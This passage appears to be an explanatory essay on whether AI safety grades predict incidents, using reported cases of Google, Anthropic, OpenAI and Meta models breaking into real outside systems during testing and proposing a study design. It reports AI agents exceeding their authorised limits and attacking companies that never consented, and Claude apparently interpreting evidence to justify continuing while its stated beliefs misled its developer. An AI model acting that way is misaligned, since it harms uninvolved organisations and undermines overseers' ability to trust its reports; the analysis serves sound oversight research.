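As of early October 2026, the Future of Life Institute's latest grades were from July. Its next panel can consider the break-ins without a new criterion, because the index already counts incidents. But if reviewers simply count incidents, a company that searched 481 million records will do worse than one that never looked. They could avoid this by also grading how a company found an incident and how soon it told the public.

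The developers changed their tests and controls. Anthropic added the kind of exercise it had lacked, and set requirements that contractors must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI began to require monitoring of models' reasoning in more of its training and testing. After one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Both companies also paused some training. In September OpenAI introduced rules for reporting incidents and disclosed six earlier cases of misbehaviour, according to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test*.

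Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. It argued that it had not needed to disclose the episode because the model had done no damage and had disconnected once it recognised that the companies were real. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, said that the event showed the importance of training models "to act responsibly", and that this one had "acted appropriately". Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, replied that models were exceeding their limits and carrying out real attacks. Cable has the better argument, because companies that offer bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not invited Gemini.

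Stopping is still better than carrying on, but a few instances of it are weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. One of Anthropic's research models also stopped after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it many times from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Gemini reportedly stopped in all three of its break-ins. As with a clean test record, three out of three is compatible with a model that would carry on up to 63% of the time.

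Companies' first accounts of an incident can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described Claude's break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

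Outside investigators can correct such accounts if they have enough access. Wijk and colleagues, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their review did not cover the earlier warning signs in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR runs for at least eight weeks and includes records from outside the period of the incidents.

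### A study that could test prediction

For a proper test, researchers would first fix the grades and the list of models they are supposed to apply to, then count only what happened afterwards. If they had started on 7 July 2026, they would have had to leave out Google's break-ins and some or all of Anthropic's, and OpenAI's alone could not show whether grades predict anything.

Every company would have to report under the same rule. A simple rule would cover any case in which an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, during testing or ordinary use, even if it does no damage or stops by itself. California's definition of a critical incident is too narrow, since it apparently didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Reports would also need to state which model was involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. METR wants incident investigations to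 establish all of these, according to The Decoder.

The rule would have to define what counts as one incident. Anthropic's total is four if the researchers count incidents and seven if they count runs. Public databases can't settle such questions. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, has two entries that both appear to describe Meta's break-in. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. An AI wrote both summaries. In the study, investigators who did not know the companies' grades should classify each case and search a random sample of every company's records for incidents the company had missed.

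The researchers would then divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Anthropic's first search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. Hours of agent activity would be a better unit than runs, which vary greatly in length. The researchers would calculate separate rates for tests without safeguards and for ordinary use. They would also have to compare models of similar capability, or good grades might appear to go with more incidents merely because the companies that earn them build the strongest models.

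Such a study would have to be large. If well-graded companies' models broke out in 2 of every 100,000 runs and badly graded companies' models in 4, researchers would need about 70 incidents, and so over a million runs from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need even more if one contractor's mistake could again cause break-ins at several companies. Also, only nine companies are graded, so a single unusual one could decide the result.

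Real break-ins are rare, so the researchers should also run the same simulated exercises on every company's models, including those of the five companies with low grades. Within weeks, this would give them enough cases to compare, although they would still have to check that the exercises predict real incidents. They should also compare the grades with simpler predictors, such as a model's capability or its rate of reward hacking. If these predicted break-ins at least as well, buyers would have no reason to use the grades for that purpose.
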